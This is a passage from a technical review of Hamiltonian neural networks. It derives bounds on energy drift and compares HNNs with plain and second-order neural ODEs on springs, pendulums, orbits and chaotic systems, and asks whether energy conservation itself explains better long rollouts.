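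This leads to a second bound. The derivation is not taken from any of the papers, although it needs only elementary calculus. Consider a region of phase space in which the slope of D is at most δ. (This is the same δ as before, because J turns an arrow without changing its length.) Suppose also that a path of length at most L, lying inside the region, joins any two of its points. D can change by at most δ per unit of distance along such a path, so

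|H(T) − H(0)| = |D(0) − D(T)| ≤ δL

for as long as the rollout remains in the region. Time has dropped out. For the spring, δ is 0.001 and L is about 2, which gives a limit of 0.002 at t = 1000 and at any later time.

Both bounds multiply δ by a distance. The true system moves through phase space at speed ‖∇H‖, so it can travel at most T sup‖∇H‖ in time T. Gruver and colleagues' bound uses the whole route, including repeated laps, while the second uses a shorter path between the endpoints. The shorter path is valid for an HNN because D is a function of the state and returns to its old value whenever the state does. A plain network's error need not come from any such function, so a second lap can add as much drift as the first.

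In *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021) support the same conclusion under weaker assumptions about the error. They show that on a bounded region, an average of the slope error, which is closer to what training minimises, also limits the largest difference between Ĥ and H, apart from a constant offset. The average must weight large errors heavily, and more heavily in higher dimensions. The training data must also have some minimum density throughout the region, and the limit weakens as that density falls. They also trained an HNN on a wave equation whose solution breaks up and later regains its initial shape. The error in true energy grew while the wave was broken up and returned to zero when the shape came back, as expected if D depends only on the state.

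The pendulum experiment by Kemunto and colleagues allows a numerical check of the limit 2Δ. On the square where q and p lie between −1 and 1, their learned energy differed from the true one by at most 0.0002 once the constant was removed, so the limit is 0.0004. The HNN's drift levelled off below that, at about 0.0002. The check is rough because some test orbits leave the square. Kemunto and colleagues are cautious about treating the mismatch as the cause of the drift. But by the identity above, the only other possible source is the integrator, and the same integrator produced a drift of less than 10⁻¹⁰ on the true equations.

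Gruver and colleagues found that the energy error of their HNNs grew roughly linearly with time on chains of pendulums. The δL bound doesn't forbid this. It rules out unlimited growth inside a well-fitted region, but a rollout with many coordinates may take a long time to reach the states where D differs most from its starting value. The rollout may also leave the well-fitted region. It is hard to tell which happened without the slope error along those rollouts.

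An Ĥ with accurate values can still have inaccurate slopes. Adding a ripple of 0.0001·sin(100q) to a perfect energy changes its values by at most 0.0001 but changes the force by up to 0.01. Li and colleagues see this as a central weakness of HNNs with a single generic network, which tend to miss the fine detail of the energy and therefore have substantial errors in the vector field. A small energy drift is therefore weak evidence that the forces are right.

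Ripples also matter for the integrator, which the δL bound assumes to be exact. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, cite a theorem on the Verlet method with time step h. The change in the energy that the model should conserve is at most

Ch² + C_N h^N T,

for times T up to h^(−N). Here N is, roughly, the number of times the energy function can be differentiated before its derivatives jump or grow without limit. The first term is a fluctuation that doesn't build up, and the second is a drift. The constant C_N depends on the size of the higher derivatives, and the third derivative of that tiny ripple reaches 100. Conservative forces are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a stable simulation, as Fu and colleagues stress: the learned energy also has to be smooth. Any change in Ĥ that the integrator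 causes comes on top of δL.

### What happens to the bound outside the training data?

Over a longer time span, the guarantee depends on whether the rollout stays where δ is small. With one degree of freedom (one position and one momentum), it usually does. Suppose the recordings cover all pendulum states up to energy 1, and δL is 0.001. A rollout that starts at energy 0.5 would have to reach energy 1 to leave this region, but while it is inside, its energy stays within 0.001 of 0.5, so it never leaves. The bound then holds indefinitely, apart from integration error. Such coverage also needs little data, because one full swing passes through every state on its energy contour, and a few dozen recordings at different energies leave only narrow gaps.

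Near the separatrix at energy 2, a tiny energy error can make the predicted motion qualitatively wrong. If the real pendulum has energy 1.9995, an error of 0.001 can carry the predicted pendulum over the top, so that it rotates when the real one swings back.

The same reasoning would work for systems with many degrees of freedom if the data covered every state up to some energy, but in practice they can't. Three bodies moving in a plane have 12 coordinates, so the states of a given energy form an 11-dimensional surface, and each recording is a single curve on it. A rollout can keep its energy and still reach arrangements unlike any in the data. Longer recordings cover more of the surface they start on but never move to another energy. As Hu and colleagues note, the choice of starting states determines which energies the data represent.

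Under gravity, the surface of constant energy is unbounded, since two of three bodies can move closer together and fling the third away without changing the total energy. In Wang and colleagues' three-body test, a model with a learned energy and a leapfrog integrator produced no infinite values in 192 rollouts, but its typical error in true energy rose from 40 per cent after 100 steps to 710 per cent after 2,000. Wang and colleagues add that a generic network's potential need not rise at large distances, so bodies that would stay together under the true energy may drift apart under the learned one.

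Some systems with many coordinates are more tightly confined than this. An integrable system has as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom, and each bounded motion stays on a torus, a doughnut-like surface with half as many dimensions as the phase space. Planets would move this way if only the Sun's gravity acted on them. KAM theory shows that a small enough change to H deforms most of these tori without destroying them. Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi treat the mismatch D as such a change, and prove that a trained HNN has its own tori with high probability if its error is small enough. Their theorem doesn't give a practical threshold for that error.

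The bound is the same for new starting points inside the covered region as for the training ones. But δ is the largest slope error anywhere in the region, including the gaps between training orbits, while the training loss is an average over recorded states, so the loss can be low even when the model fits a gap badly. The region also has to be connected. If the recordings form two separate energy bands, the slopes within each band do not determine the energy difference between the bands. This does not matter for a rollout that stays in one band.

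The data do not limit δ at energies above the training range, and the HNN conserves its learned energy exactly even if that energy is wrong. Suppose an HNN has seen only pendulum swings of up to 0.2 radians and has learned the energy of a spring, Ĥ = (q² + p²)/2. This fits the training range very well, with a force error of at most 0.0013. But if the pendulum starts at the bottom with energy 3, the real one goes over the top, while the predicted one swings out to 2.45 radians (140 degrees) and turns back. Along the predicted path, Ĥ stays at exactly 3, but the true energy falls to 1.77 at each turning point and returns to 3 at the bottom. A later section covers measured failures of this kind.

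A larger system is less of a problem if the model builds Ĥ by adding one term per part. Each part contributes at most its own δL to the drift, so the limit on the drift grows in proportion to the number of parts. The total energy typically does too, so the limit stays about the same as a fraction of it. This helps only while each part stays in states that the training data cover. The argument doesn't apply to systems with friction, because their true energy should fall.

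### Accurate energy and the wrong state

Neither energy bound limits how far the predicted state can be from the true one. For integrable systems, the best available result is a theorem in *Data-driven Prediction of General Hamiltonian Dynamics via Learning Exactly-Symplectic Maps* (Chen and Tao, 2021). It applies to networks that learn a symplectic map from one state to the next, not to HNNs, but the errors follow the same pattern as for the spring. The quantities that label the orbit stay within a constant times ε of their true values, and the position along the orbit drifts by at most a constant times εt. These bounds hold for times up to about 1/ε and for almost all starting points, except some close to resonances between the system's frequencies.

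Conservation can improve timing indirectly. A pendulum's period depends on its energy, so if the energy in a plain network's predictions drifts steadily, the predicted period becomes increasingly wrong and the timing error grows with the square of time. In an HNN's predictions, the energy stays in a narrow band, and the timing error grows only in proportion to time. This benefit doesn't appear in the spring example because a spring's period is the same at every energy.

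Errors grow much faster in chaotic systems, where the distance between two nearby states grows on average as e^(λt), and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Gruver and colleagues explain why this limits how far ahead any learned model can predict. After a short time τ, an error δ in the vector field can put the prediction about τδ away from the true state. Even if the model were perfect from then on, the true dynamics would stretch that gap exponentially. With λ = 1, a gap of 10⁻⁶ reaches 1 after about 14 units of time, and a gap of 10⁻⁹ reaches it after about 21. Making a model a thousand times more accurate therefore extends its useful predictions by only about 7 units of time. This can happen without any change in energy, because the two states can separate along the same energy surface.

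Chen and Tao note that a system with one degree of freedom and a fixed energy function is never chaotic, because conserving energy confines it to a curve. Errors can still grow exponentially for a time. In their example, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x, almost any small constant error in the two rates produces a prediction error that grows as e^t. A pendulum balanced upright closely follows these equations, so an HNN with a tiny error may predict that it falls to the wrong side.

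With two degrees of freedom, the energy surface has three dimensions, so motion on it can be chaotic. Chen and Tao used the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving around the centre of a galaxy, whose motion is mostly regular at low energy and increasingly chaotic at higher energy. On a regular orbit, errors grew linearly for their symplectic map and for a separable HNN trained through a symplectic integrator. A generic HNN's error grew exponentially until it reached the size of the orbit. That HNN was trained on rates estimated between states 0.5 time units apart, which is coarse, so its error may be due as much to the data as to the design.

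The comparison on a chaotic orbit used the overall pattern of states visited instead of the state at each moment. Every model except the plain vector-field network gave a pattern similar to the true one. For a chaotic system, this is a more realistic aim than predicting individual states. The model's predictions of the star's position become inaccurate, but they still show roughly where the star spends its time.

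Even that statistical accuracy depends on learning the right energy. *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos* studies the case where a system becomes more chaotic beyond the training range.

In *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026), an ordinary HNN remained a valid Hamiltonian model under those conditions, but its motion was far too regular. Its measured Lyapunov exponent was 0.066, against 0.263 for the true system, so nearby predicted trajectories took about four times as long to separate as true ones. Averaging 20 such networks did not help and gave an exponent of 0.057.

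## Do energy-conserving networks stay accurate over longer time spans?

On simple frictionless systems, HNNs keep the true energy much closer to constant than plain networks do, and the gap widens as the rollout gets longer. HNNs usually predict positions more accurately too, but the improvement is smaller, and in some tests neither network predicts them well. How much an HNN helps also depends on the system, the noise in the recordings and the amount of training data.

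### The first experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared an HNN with a plain vector-field network of the same width and depth. For a spring and a pendulum, they simulated 25 training and 25 test trajectories with 30 states each, and added random noise to every state. For two bodies that attract each other, they simulated 200 near-circular orbits with 50 states each and kept a fifth of them for testing. They trained both networks on rates of change, then ran each one forward from a random test state. They measured energy error as the mean squared difference between the true energy of the predicted motion and that of the real motion.

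| System | Fit error, plain | Fit error, HNN | Energy error, plain | Energy error, HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.0004 |
| Pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Two bodies | 0.00003 | 0.000003 | 0.06 | 0.00004 |

On the spring, the two networks fitted the rates of change equally well, but the plain network's squared energy error was about 450 times larger. Its energy was typically off by 0.41 and the HNN's by 0.02, on a system with energies between 0.2 and 1. However, noise in the recorded states limits how low either network's fit error can go, which could hide a real difference in fit.

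The pendulum result is much weaker. The typical energy error fell only from about 0.20 to 0.16. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) reports almost the same outcome in a similar experiment, where the energy error was 0.041 for the plain network and 0.029 for the HNN. The gain in the 2019 experiment was probably small because 750 noisy states were too few to learn the pendulum's energy contours accurately. The HNN's advantage is much larger in a later pendulum experiment with more data and no noise.

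In the two-body experiment, the HNN also fitted the rates of change about ten times better, so conservation alone can't explain its lower energy error. After one orbit, the plain network's prediction had completely diverged from the true motion, while the HNN's had only a small error. By t = 50 both predictions had left the true orbits, but the HNN's energy was still roughly steady, while the plain network's bodies were flying off in opposite directions. In all three experiments, the test states came from the same energy ranges or orbit types as the training states.

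In *Mastering high-dimensional dynamics with Hamiltonian neural networks*, Miller, Lindner and colleagues (2020) trained networks on one full oscillation of a spring, at many different energies, and had them predict eight. The plain network lost almost 10 per cent of the energy, while the HNN stayed within 0.01 per cent. They then tried oscillators with up to nine position coordinates. The HNN's energy error was up to 4 times lower than the plain network's for ordinary springs, and up to 20 times lower for springs whose force grows with the cube of the displacement. With six coordinates, the HNN's relative energy error fell slowly as training data increased, roughly as N^(−0.22), where N is the number of training examples, so halving the error would take about 23 times as much data.

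### A closely matched comparison on the pendulum

Kemunto and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to minimize the differences between the two networks. The networks were almost the same size and used the same recordings, estimated rates, training settings and RK4 integrator, with a step of 0.01. The recordings were 100 noise-free pendulum trajectories, each 10 time units long. Seventy were for training, which gave almost 70,000 examples, and 15 were for testing. Kemunto and colleagues trained each network five times, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data, and made predictions up to t = 100.

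The table gives the energy drift and the mean squared trajectory error, averaged over the five runs.

| Rollout length | Energy drift, plain | Energy drift, HNN | Trajectory error, plain | Trajectory error, HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 0.0019 | 0.0002 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
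| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

At t = 10, the length of the training trajectories, the HNN's trajectory error was only 1.2 times lower, well within the variation between runs. At t = 100, its trajectory error was 15.8 times lower and its energy drift was 42 times lower.

The HNN's energy drift levelled off by t = 5, before the end of the first full swing. The plain network's drift grew roughly in proportion to time, increasing about ninefold between t = 10 and t = 100. Between t = 50 and t = 100, the squared trajectory error rose by a factor of 4 for the HNN and 14 for the plain network, so the errors themselves grew by factors of 2 and 3.7. These figures are close to the growth in timing error expected from the previous section, which is twofold when energy is steady and fourfold when it drifts.

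The drift also roughly agrees with the energy bounds in the previous section. The typical error in the HNN's arrows was about 0.0003. If we use this in place of the worst-case error, the bound that grows with time allows a drift of about 0.04 at t = 100, and the bound that doesn't grow allows about 0.0009. The measured drift was 0.0002. Only the growing bound applies to the plain network. It allows a drift of about 0.06, and the measured drift was 0.009.

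The factor of 15.8 makes the practical difference look larger than it is, because it compares squared errors. At t = 100, the typical error in the state was about 0.06 for the plain network and 0.015 for the HNN, while the pendulum swung roughly 0.7 radians to either side. The plain network's predictions were still fairly accurate after sixteen swings.

The five plain networks also differed greatly from one another. At t = 100, the standard deviation of their trajectory error was 1.5 times the mean, compared with 0.6 times for the HNNs. With only five runs, a spread that large suggests that one or two bad runs account for much of the average, so the gap between typical runs is probably smaller than 15.8. This variation is itself a disadvantage, because a user who trains one plain network can't tell in advance whether it will be a bad one. All five runs used the same recordings, so the experiment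 didn't test how much the result would change with different data.

Kemunto and colleagues also divided the test trajectories into three groups by energy. After 10 time units, the plain network's drift was 4.3 times larger in the highest group than in the lowest, and the HNN's was 2.5 times larger. The HNN's advantage widened from a factor of about 3 to about 6, and they conclude that it widens where the pendulum behaves less like a spring. However, the energies rise about sixfold from the lowest group to the highest, so neither network's drift grew as a fraction of the pendulum's energy. The swings were also fairly moderate. Every trajectory started with q and p between −1 and 1, which limits the energy to 0.96, slightly less than that of a pendulum released from the horizontal.

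### Less data, slower steps and a poor choice of integrator

The plain network did better only with the smallest training set. Kemunto and colleagues retrained both networks on 8, 16, 32 and 64 trajectories and measured the squared error in the predicted rates of change. With 8 trajectories, the plain network's error was half the HNN's. Its error was 3 times the HNN's with 16 trajectories, 5.3 times with 32 and 2.7 times with 64.

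This is surprising, because a correct assumption about the physics should help most when there are few examples. Miller and colleagues had seen something similar in 2020 with a chain of oscillators, each with two resting positions. With many oscillators and few training examples, the plain network occasionally had a lower energy error than the HNN. They say this is because an HNN needs enough data to learn the energy surface well and get its slopes right. They add that neither network learned well in those cases, so the best remedy was to use an HNN with more data.

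The crossover on the pendulum is not conclusive. Kemunto and colleagues measured only the rates of change in this test, and an HNN that predicts those rates less accurately could still drift less over a long rollout. The five runs also appear to have shared the same eight trajectories, so a different set might move the crossover point.

An HNN is also slower than a plain network because it computes extra gradients. On one processor core, a single RK4 step took 2.2 milliseconds with the HNN, 0.8 with the plain network, and less than 0.1 with the exact pendulum equations. For a system this simple, a learned model makes sense only if the equations are unknown.

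Verlet needs fewer gradients than RK4 and cut the HNN's time per step to 1.4 milliseconds, but in the one run that Kemunto and colleagues tested, it increased the energy drift at t = 100 from 0.0003 to 0.0008, and the drift was still growing. Verlet is not symplectic for a generic HNN. Kemunto and colleagues suggest either using separate networks for kinetic and potential energy or keeping the generic HNN and switching to the implicit midpoint rule, but they did not test either option.

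### Orbits in three dimensions

Kemunto and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Kepler problem, in which a body orbits a fixed centre under gravity. The body's state in three dimensions consists of six numbers. They trained larger networks on 42 near-circular trajectories, each 6 time units long, and predicted the motion up to t = 10, about 1.3 orbits at the average starting radius.

At t = 10, the HNN's energy drift was 8 times lower than the plain network's, its squared trajectory error was 5.5 times lower, and its drift in angular momentum was 4.2 times lower. The true system conserves angular momentum, which measures rotation about the centre, but neither network is built to conserve it. The HNN must therefore have learned the symmetry of the force more accurately from the data.

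The HNN's predictions were still poor. Its squared trajectory error was 0.61, or a typical error of about 0.8 on orbits with a radius of around 1.15. Its energy drifted by 0.04, about a tenth of a typical orbit's energy, while the plain network's drifted by 0.33, about three quarters. The HNN's drift had slowed by t = 10 but, unlike on the pendulum, had not levelled off.

The HNN's advantage in trajectory error was also largest at the start. Its error was about 27 times lower at t = 1 and 2.5 times lower at t = 2. This suggests that the HNN fitted the rates of change better to begin with, as Greydanus and colleagues' HNN did with two bodies, because an advantage that came only from slower accumulation of errors would start small and grow. Kemunto and colleagues suspect that there was too little training data for a system with six coordinates.

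### Predicting with a new time step

In 2019, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared three graph networks: a next-step predictor, a plain vector-field network and a Hamiltonian network. They trained all three with a time step of 0.1, then made 20-step rollouts with shorter and longer time steps.

With RK4, both vector-field models generalized to new time steps better than the next-step predictor. Since the plain vector-field network has no conservation law built in, this benefit comes from modelling rates of change. When Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained on a mixture of time steps from 0.02 to 0.2, the next-step predictor matched the other two within that range but was still worse outside it. Above 0.3, predictions were very inaccurate for every model and even for the true equations, so the steps were too large for the integrator.

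The Hamiltonian structure mattered more with cruder integrators. With Euler's method and the second- and third-order Runge–Kutta methods, the plain vector-field network was more accurate than the Hamiltonian one at the step size used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply at other step sizes. It had learned rates of change that compensated for the errors of its integrator at that step size. The Hamiltonian network was less able to compensate, and its error stayed roughly the same when the step size changed. It also usually became more accurate when Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues replaced its integrator with a better one after training, whereas the plain network became much worse.

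The exception was a Hamiltonian network trained with a first- or second-order symplectic integrator, which also worked well only at the time step used in training. We would expect this if the network had learned a modified Hamiltonian specific to that time step.

Over 20 steps with RK4, the plain vector-field network conserved energy slightly better than the Hamiltonian network. With a third-order symplectic integrator, the Hamiltonian network conserved energy about 3 times better. In the longest test, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used the best run of each model to predict the motion of six particles over 500 steps. Only the Hamiltonian network's path still looked the same as the true one at the end. This is a single example, but it fits the pendulum result, where the benefit to the predicted states became clear only in long rollouts.

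### Chaotic systems

Greydanus and colleagues' test on three bodies, a chaotic system, shows that one network can conserve energy much better than another without predicting motion more accurately. The HNN's energy error was more than 2,000 times lower than the plain network's. The fit errors were 0.49 for the HNN and 0.38 for the plain network, but they varied so much between trials that the difference means little. Greydanus and colleagues put the results in an appendix because neither network predicted the motion well.

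The double pendulum is also chaotic at higher energies. As described earlier, Cranmer and colleagues' Lagrangian network had a much smaller energy error on it than a plain network did. An HNN can do worse than a plain network if given the wrong inputs. In *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates*, Choudhary, Lindner and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of network on angles and angular velocities instead of canonical momenta. The plain network's rollout gradually left the true path, while the HNN's failed dramatically, for the same reason as in the earlier relativity problem.

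They fixed this by adding a small network that converts the inputs into new coordinates before they reach the HNN. The HNN predicts rates of change in the new coordinates, and the chain rule converts those rates back to the original coordinates for comparison with the recordings. The two networks train together, so nobody has to supply the correct momenta. The combined model predicted the double pendulum's motion accurately over long rollouts, even with modest noise in the training data.

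Several groups have used the Hénon–Heiles system, the model of a star's orbit from the previous section. In *Physics enhanced neural networks predict order and chaos*, Choudhary, Lindner and colleagues (2019) trained an HNN and a plain network on orbits with energies below 1/6, above which the star can escape. They then used each network to estimate what fraction of new orbits was chaotic at each energy. The HNN's estimates were close to the true values, while the plain network's were far off, especially at high energies, where most orbits are chaotic.

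Choudhary and colleagues also checked the networks' Lyapunov exponents, but this is weaker evidence. In a Hamiltonian system, these exponents come in pairs of opposite sign, so for every direction in which nearby states separate, there is another in which they converge at the same rate. The HNN's exponents were paired, and the plain network's were not. Every HNN has paired exponents, even with random weights, so the pairing doesn't show that this one had learned the true motion, though the researchers take it as a sign that it had. The HNN's largest exponent also grew with energy in about the right way, which is more informative because the design does not guarantee it.

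Khoo and colleagues compared a generic and a separable HNN on one chaotic Hénon–Heiles trajectory with an energy of 0.166, up to t = 18.8. The generic HNN had a position error of 0.176 and a true-energy error of 0.099, about 60 per cent of the total energy. The separable HNN had errors of 0.070 and 0.019. Chaos is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, because the Lyapunov exponent they report would make a small error grow only about fourteenfold in that time. The starting position was slightly outside the training region, which may have contributed. The test used one training run and no plain network, so it is evidence about separability but doesn't show whether conservation helped.

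*Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* also compares models that all conserve a learned energy. Its networks take an extra input that controls how strongly the system departs from simple oscillation. Choi trained them at settings where the motion was mostly regular and tested them at higher settings, where much of it was chaotic. On the standard Hénon–Heiles system, the true Lyapunov exponent at the highest setting was 0.095, but a conventional HNN gave 0.025, so its predicted motion was again much too regular.

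A random-feature HNN gave 0.100. Its hidden layers keep their random initial weights, and only the output layer is fitted to the data, using least squares with a penalty on large weights. This fit takes a single calculation, so Choi could try hundreds of settings for the size of the random weights and choose the one that best predicted a held-out case within the training range. On all four systems in the study, the random-feature HNN's exponent was within about 8 per cent of the true value at the highest setting, while the conventional HNN's was at least 40 per cent too low. Making the conventional network wider or changing its activation function did not reliably close the gap. Energy conservation can't explain the random-feature network's success, because the conventional HNN has it too, and the reason is still unclear.

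## Is conservation itself the cause of the gain?

An HNN differs from a plain network in several ways, so a more accurate rollout doesn't show that conservation is the cause. In 2019, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues attributed better energy conservation to the learned Hamiltonian and accuracy at new time steps to the integrator. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues concluded that HNNs predict better mainly because of the second-order bias, the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity, and not because they conserve energy or are symplectic. Their experiments make a good case for the second-order bias but a weaker one against conservation, and the 2026 pendulum experiment is hard to explain without conservation.

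### Which networks make which assumptions

Only some HNNs make all four of the assumptions that Gruver and colleagues list. If one generic network supplies Ĥ(q, p), it has to learn the rate of change of position, ∂Ĥ/∂p, as well as that of momentum. The second-order bias comes from splitting the energy into a kinetic term with a learned mass matrix M(q) and a potential V(q), as Symplectic ODE-Net does. The velocity is then M⁻¹(q)p, and V appears only in the equation for the momentum's rate of change.

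A network can have the same bias without any energy function. Gruver and colleagues' second-order Neural ODE takes position q and velocity v as inputs and outputs only an acceleration A:

dq/dt = v,  dv/dt = A(q, v).

For the pendulum, the first equation is correct from the start, and the network has to learn only −sin q.

Conservation and symplectic structure are harder to separate. By Poincaré's lemma, any vector field that is symplectic on the whole of an ordinary flat phase space comes from some function Ĥ, which the motion conserves. The table therefore lists conservation and symplectic structure as one property. All five networks model rates of change.

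| Network | Second-order bias | Conserves a learned energy and is symplectic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Neural ODE | No | No |
| Neural ODE with a symplectic penalty | No | Approximately |
| Second-order Neural ODE | Yes | No |
| HNN with one generic network | No | Yes |
| HNN with a kinetic–potential split | Yes | Yes |

Gruver and colleagues tested these networks on two kinds of simulated frictionless systems: chains of pendulums with rigid links, described by angles, and pendulums with spring links, described by Cartesian coordinates. They ran each model for 20 times the training length.

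### Energy error and rollout error fall together

In their first experiment, Gruver and colleagues compared each model's error in true energy with its error in the predicted state. The HNNs predicted states more accurately than the plain Neural ODEs, but both kinds of network lay along the same line, so a model's rollout error predicted its energy error regardless of its type. The team infers that HNNs are not inherently better at conserving energy, so conservation can't explain their better rollouts.

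That inference has a gap, because conservation may itself reduce rollout error. If a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering cholesterol, it would appear to do nothing in a comparison of treated and untreated patients with the same cholesterol level. Similarly, if less energy drift keeps the predicted state closer to the true one, both errors fall together, and an HNN stays on the line as it moves down. The plot would look much the same whether conservation caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

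Part of the relationship is also unavoidable. Energy is a function of the state, so a small error in the state guarantees a small error in the energy. But a prediction with the right orbit and the wrong timing can have a small energy error and a large state error, and on simple systems this makes the two kinds of network easy to tell apart. In the pendulum experiment by Kemunto and colleagues, the HNN and the plain network had nearly equal trajectory errors at t = 10, but the plain network's energy drift was 4.6 times larger. Gruver and colleagues' chains were harder to learn, and the true energy drifted steadily even in their HNNs' rollouts, so their result may well be right for those systems.

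### A penalty instead of a built-in energy

Their second experiment tried to give a Neural ODE the symplectic structure of an HNN without changing what the network outputs. They added a term to the training loss,

‖(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF‖²,

where F is the vector field and DF is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the state. The term is zero everywhere exactly when the field is symplectic. For a single pendulum, it equals twice the square of the field's divergence, so it penalises any growth or shrinkage of area in phase space.

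Even at the best penalty strength, the improvement in long rollouts was negligible. Models that were closer to symplectic didn't consistently predict better, and sometimes predicted worse.

In *Unifying physical systems' inductive biases in neural ODE using dynamics constraints*, Lim and Kasim (2022) used the same penalty and found a large benefit. They trained on 250 noisy trajectories of a spring and 250 of a pendulum, then ran each model to t = 100, about 16 times the training length. The table gives the median error in true energy over 100 test trajectories.

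| System | Plain Neural ODE | Neural ODE with penalty | HNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.086 | 0.0017 | 0.0065 |
| Pendulum | Numerical overflow | 0.024 | 0.015 |

On the spring, adding the penalty to the Neural ODE reduced its energy error about fiftyfold, to less than the HNN's. Neither version of the Neural ODE had a second-order bias, so the improvement must come from the penalty. Lim and Kasim suspect that an HNN's exact structure makes it less flexible when the data are noisy.

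The two results don't necessarily conflict. Lim and Kasim measured energy error on systems with one position coordinate, while Gruver and colleagues measured state error, mostly on larger systems. A penalty could reduce energy drift without making the predicted states of a long chain much more accurate, particularly if the chain is chaotic.

A failed penalty is also weaker evidence than a failed constraint would be, because a model can have a tiny penalty and still gain a lot of energy. The outward-spiralling spring model from earlier, with ε = 0.001, has a penalty of only 8ε², or 0.000008, yet its energy grows 7.4-fold by t = 1000. Lim and Kasim guarded against this by making the penalty as strong as they could without spoiling the fit, with weights of 100,000 for the spring and 10,000 for the pendulum. They list having to tune this weight as a drawback of the method. An HNN needs no such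 tuning because its penalty is zero by construction.

### Adding the second-order bias

The third experiment is the strongest part of Gruver and colleagues' case. Adding the second-order bias to a Neural ODE brought its rollout error most of the way down to the HNN's. On the spring pendulums, the second-order Neural ODE matched the HNN or did slightly better. The bias also helped HNNs, as those with the kinetic–potential split clearly outperformed generic ones. Khoo and colleagues also found that a separable HNN outperformed a generic one. Since all these HNNs conserve a learned energy, conservation can't account for the differences between them.

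Gruver and colleagues also tested three other systems. A gyroscope followed the same pattern as the chains, but on a magnetic pendulum and a freely spinning rigid body, the plain Neural ODE outperformed both the HNN and the second-order Neural ODE. They suspect that HNNs are hard to train stably on such complex systems, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the second-order Neural ODE also did worse than the plain one.

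Work on graph networks is consistent with the main result. *SEGNO* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second-order graph network with no learned energy and reported significant improvements over earlier models on molecular dynamics and motion capture. The design also replaced discrete jumps between states with continuous motion, so the improvement isn't due to the second-order bias alone. *Enhancing the Inductive Biases of Graph Neural ODE for Modeling Physical Systems* describes Neural ODEs with suitable biases as performing similarly to Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks.

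However, the second-order bias isn't independent of conservation, a point that Gruver and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a second-order network for the single pendulum correctly learns that acceleration depends only on the angle q. Any smooth function of one variable is the derivative of another, so the learned acceleration A(q) equals −V′(q) for some potential V(q). The network then conserves v²/2 + V(q), which makes it equivalent to an HNN even though no energy was built in.

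With two or more positions, the overlap is only partial. A force of (−y, x) on a particle at (x, y) depends only on position, but it pushes the particle round in circles and adds energy on every lap, so no potential can produce it. Still, for two positions, a second-order network in Cartesian coordinates automatically meets five of the six separate conditions that a symplectic field must satisfy at every state, if the masses are equal and the network has learned to ignore velocity. The sixth is that the force doesn't circulate. A second-order Neural ODE that matches an HNN may therefore do so partly because it nearly conserves an energy.

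### Why angles leave a gap

The second-order Neural ODE still performed worse than the HNN on the chains of rigid pendulums. Gruver and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the coordinates. When a chain's motion is described by angles, its energy is a much simpler function than its accelerations, and so should be easier to learn.

The two-link pendulum shows the difference. Hang a second, identical pendulum from the first, with all masses, lengths and gravity equal to 1. Let q₁ and q₂ be the angles of the rods from the vertical, and write Δ for q₁ − q₂. The energy is determined by

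M = [2, cos Δ; cos Δ, 1] and V = −2 cos q₁ − cos q₂.

Only the cos Δ entries of the mass matrix M change as the pendulum moves. An HNN with the kinetic–potential split has to learn V and either M or, in many versions, its slightly more complicated inverse. It then gets the equations of motion by automatic differentiation.

A second-order Neural ODE has to learn the accelerations themselves:

dv₁/dt = [−2 sin q₁ + cos Δ sin q₂ − sin Δ (v₂² + v₁² cos Δ)] / (1 + sin²Δ),

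dv₂/dt = [−2 sin q₂ + 2 cos Δ sin q₁ + sin Δ (2v₁² + v₂² cos Δ)] / (1 + sin²Δ).

These equations describe the same motion but have many more terms. They depend on all four numbers in the state, whereas M and V depend only on the two angles. Adding a third link only gives the mass matrix more entries of the same kind, each a constant times the cosine of a difference between two angles. But *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints* states that the equations of motion would then fill more than a page.

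Much of this advantage comes from assuming that kinetic energy is quadratic in momentum. A network learning a generic Ĥ(q, p) would also have to learn a function of four variables. Gruver and colleagues used Cartesian coordinates for the spring pendulums, so the mass matrix is constant and the forces are about as simple as the energy. This would explain why the HNN had no advantage there.

Even when the energy has a short formula, the learned vector field can be inaccurate, because it depends on the slopes of the learned energy, and small ripples can have steep slopes. Li and colleagues point out that networks of this kind tend to learn broad variations first and fine detail later. Learning the energy should therefore help most when the energy is smooth as well as simple.

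### Ten networks that all conserve energy

The benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, published in 2021, shows how much prediction can vary when every model conserves a learned energy. Eight of its ten models cover every combination of three choices:

- a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian;
- one generic network or a kinetic–potential split;
- raw angles or their sines and cosines as inputs.

The other two models, one Hamiltonian and one Lagrangian, use Cartesian coordinates with explicit constraints.

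Zhong and colleagues trained all ten models on 800 slightly noisy trajectories of each system, fitting four predicted steps at a time, and tested them on rollouts of up to 20 steps. The two models with explicit constraints did best on every system. Their lead was largest on the gyroscope, where the usual angles break down in certain orientations, a problem called gimbal lock. Zhong and colleagues report the benefit of explicit constraints as their main result.

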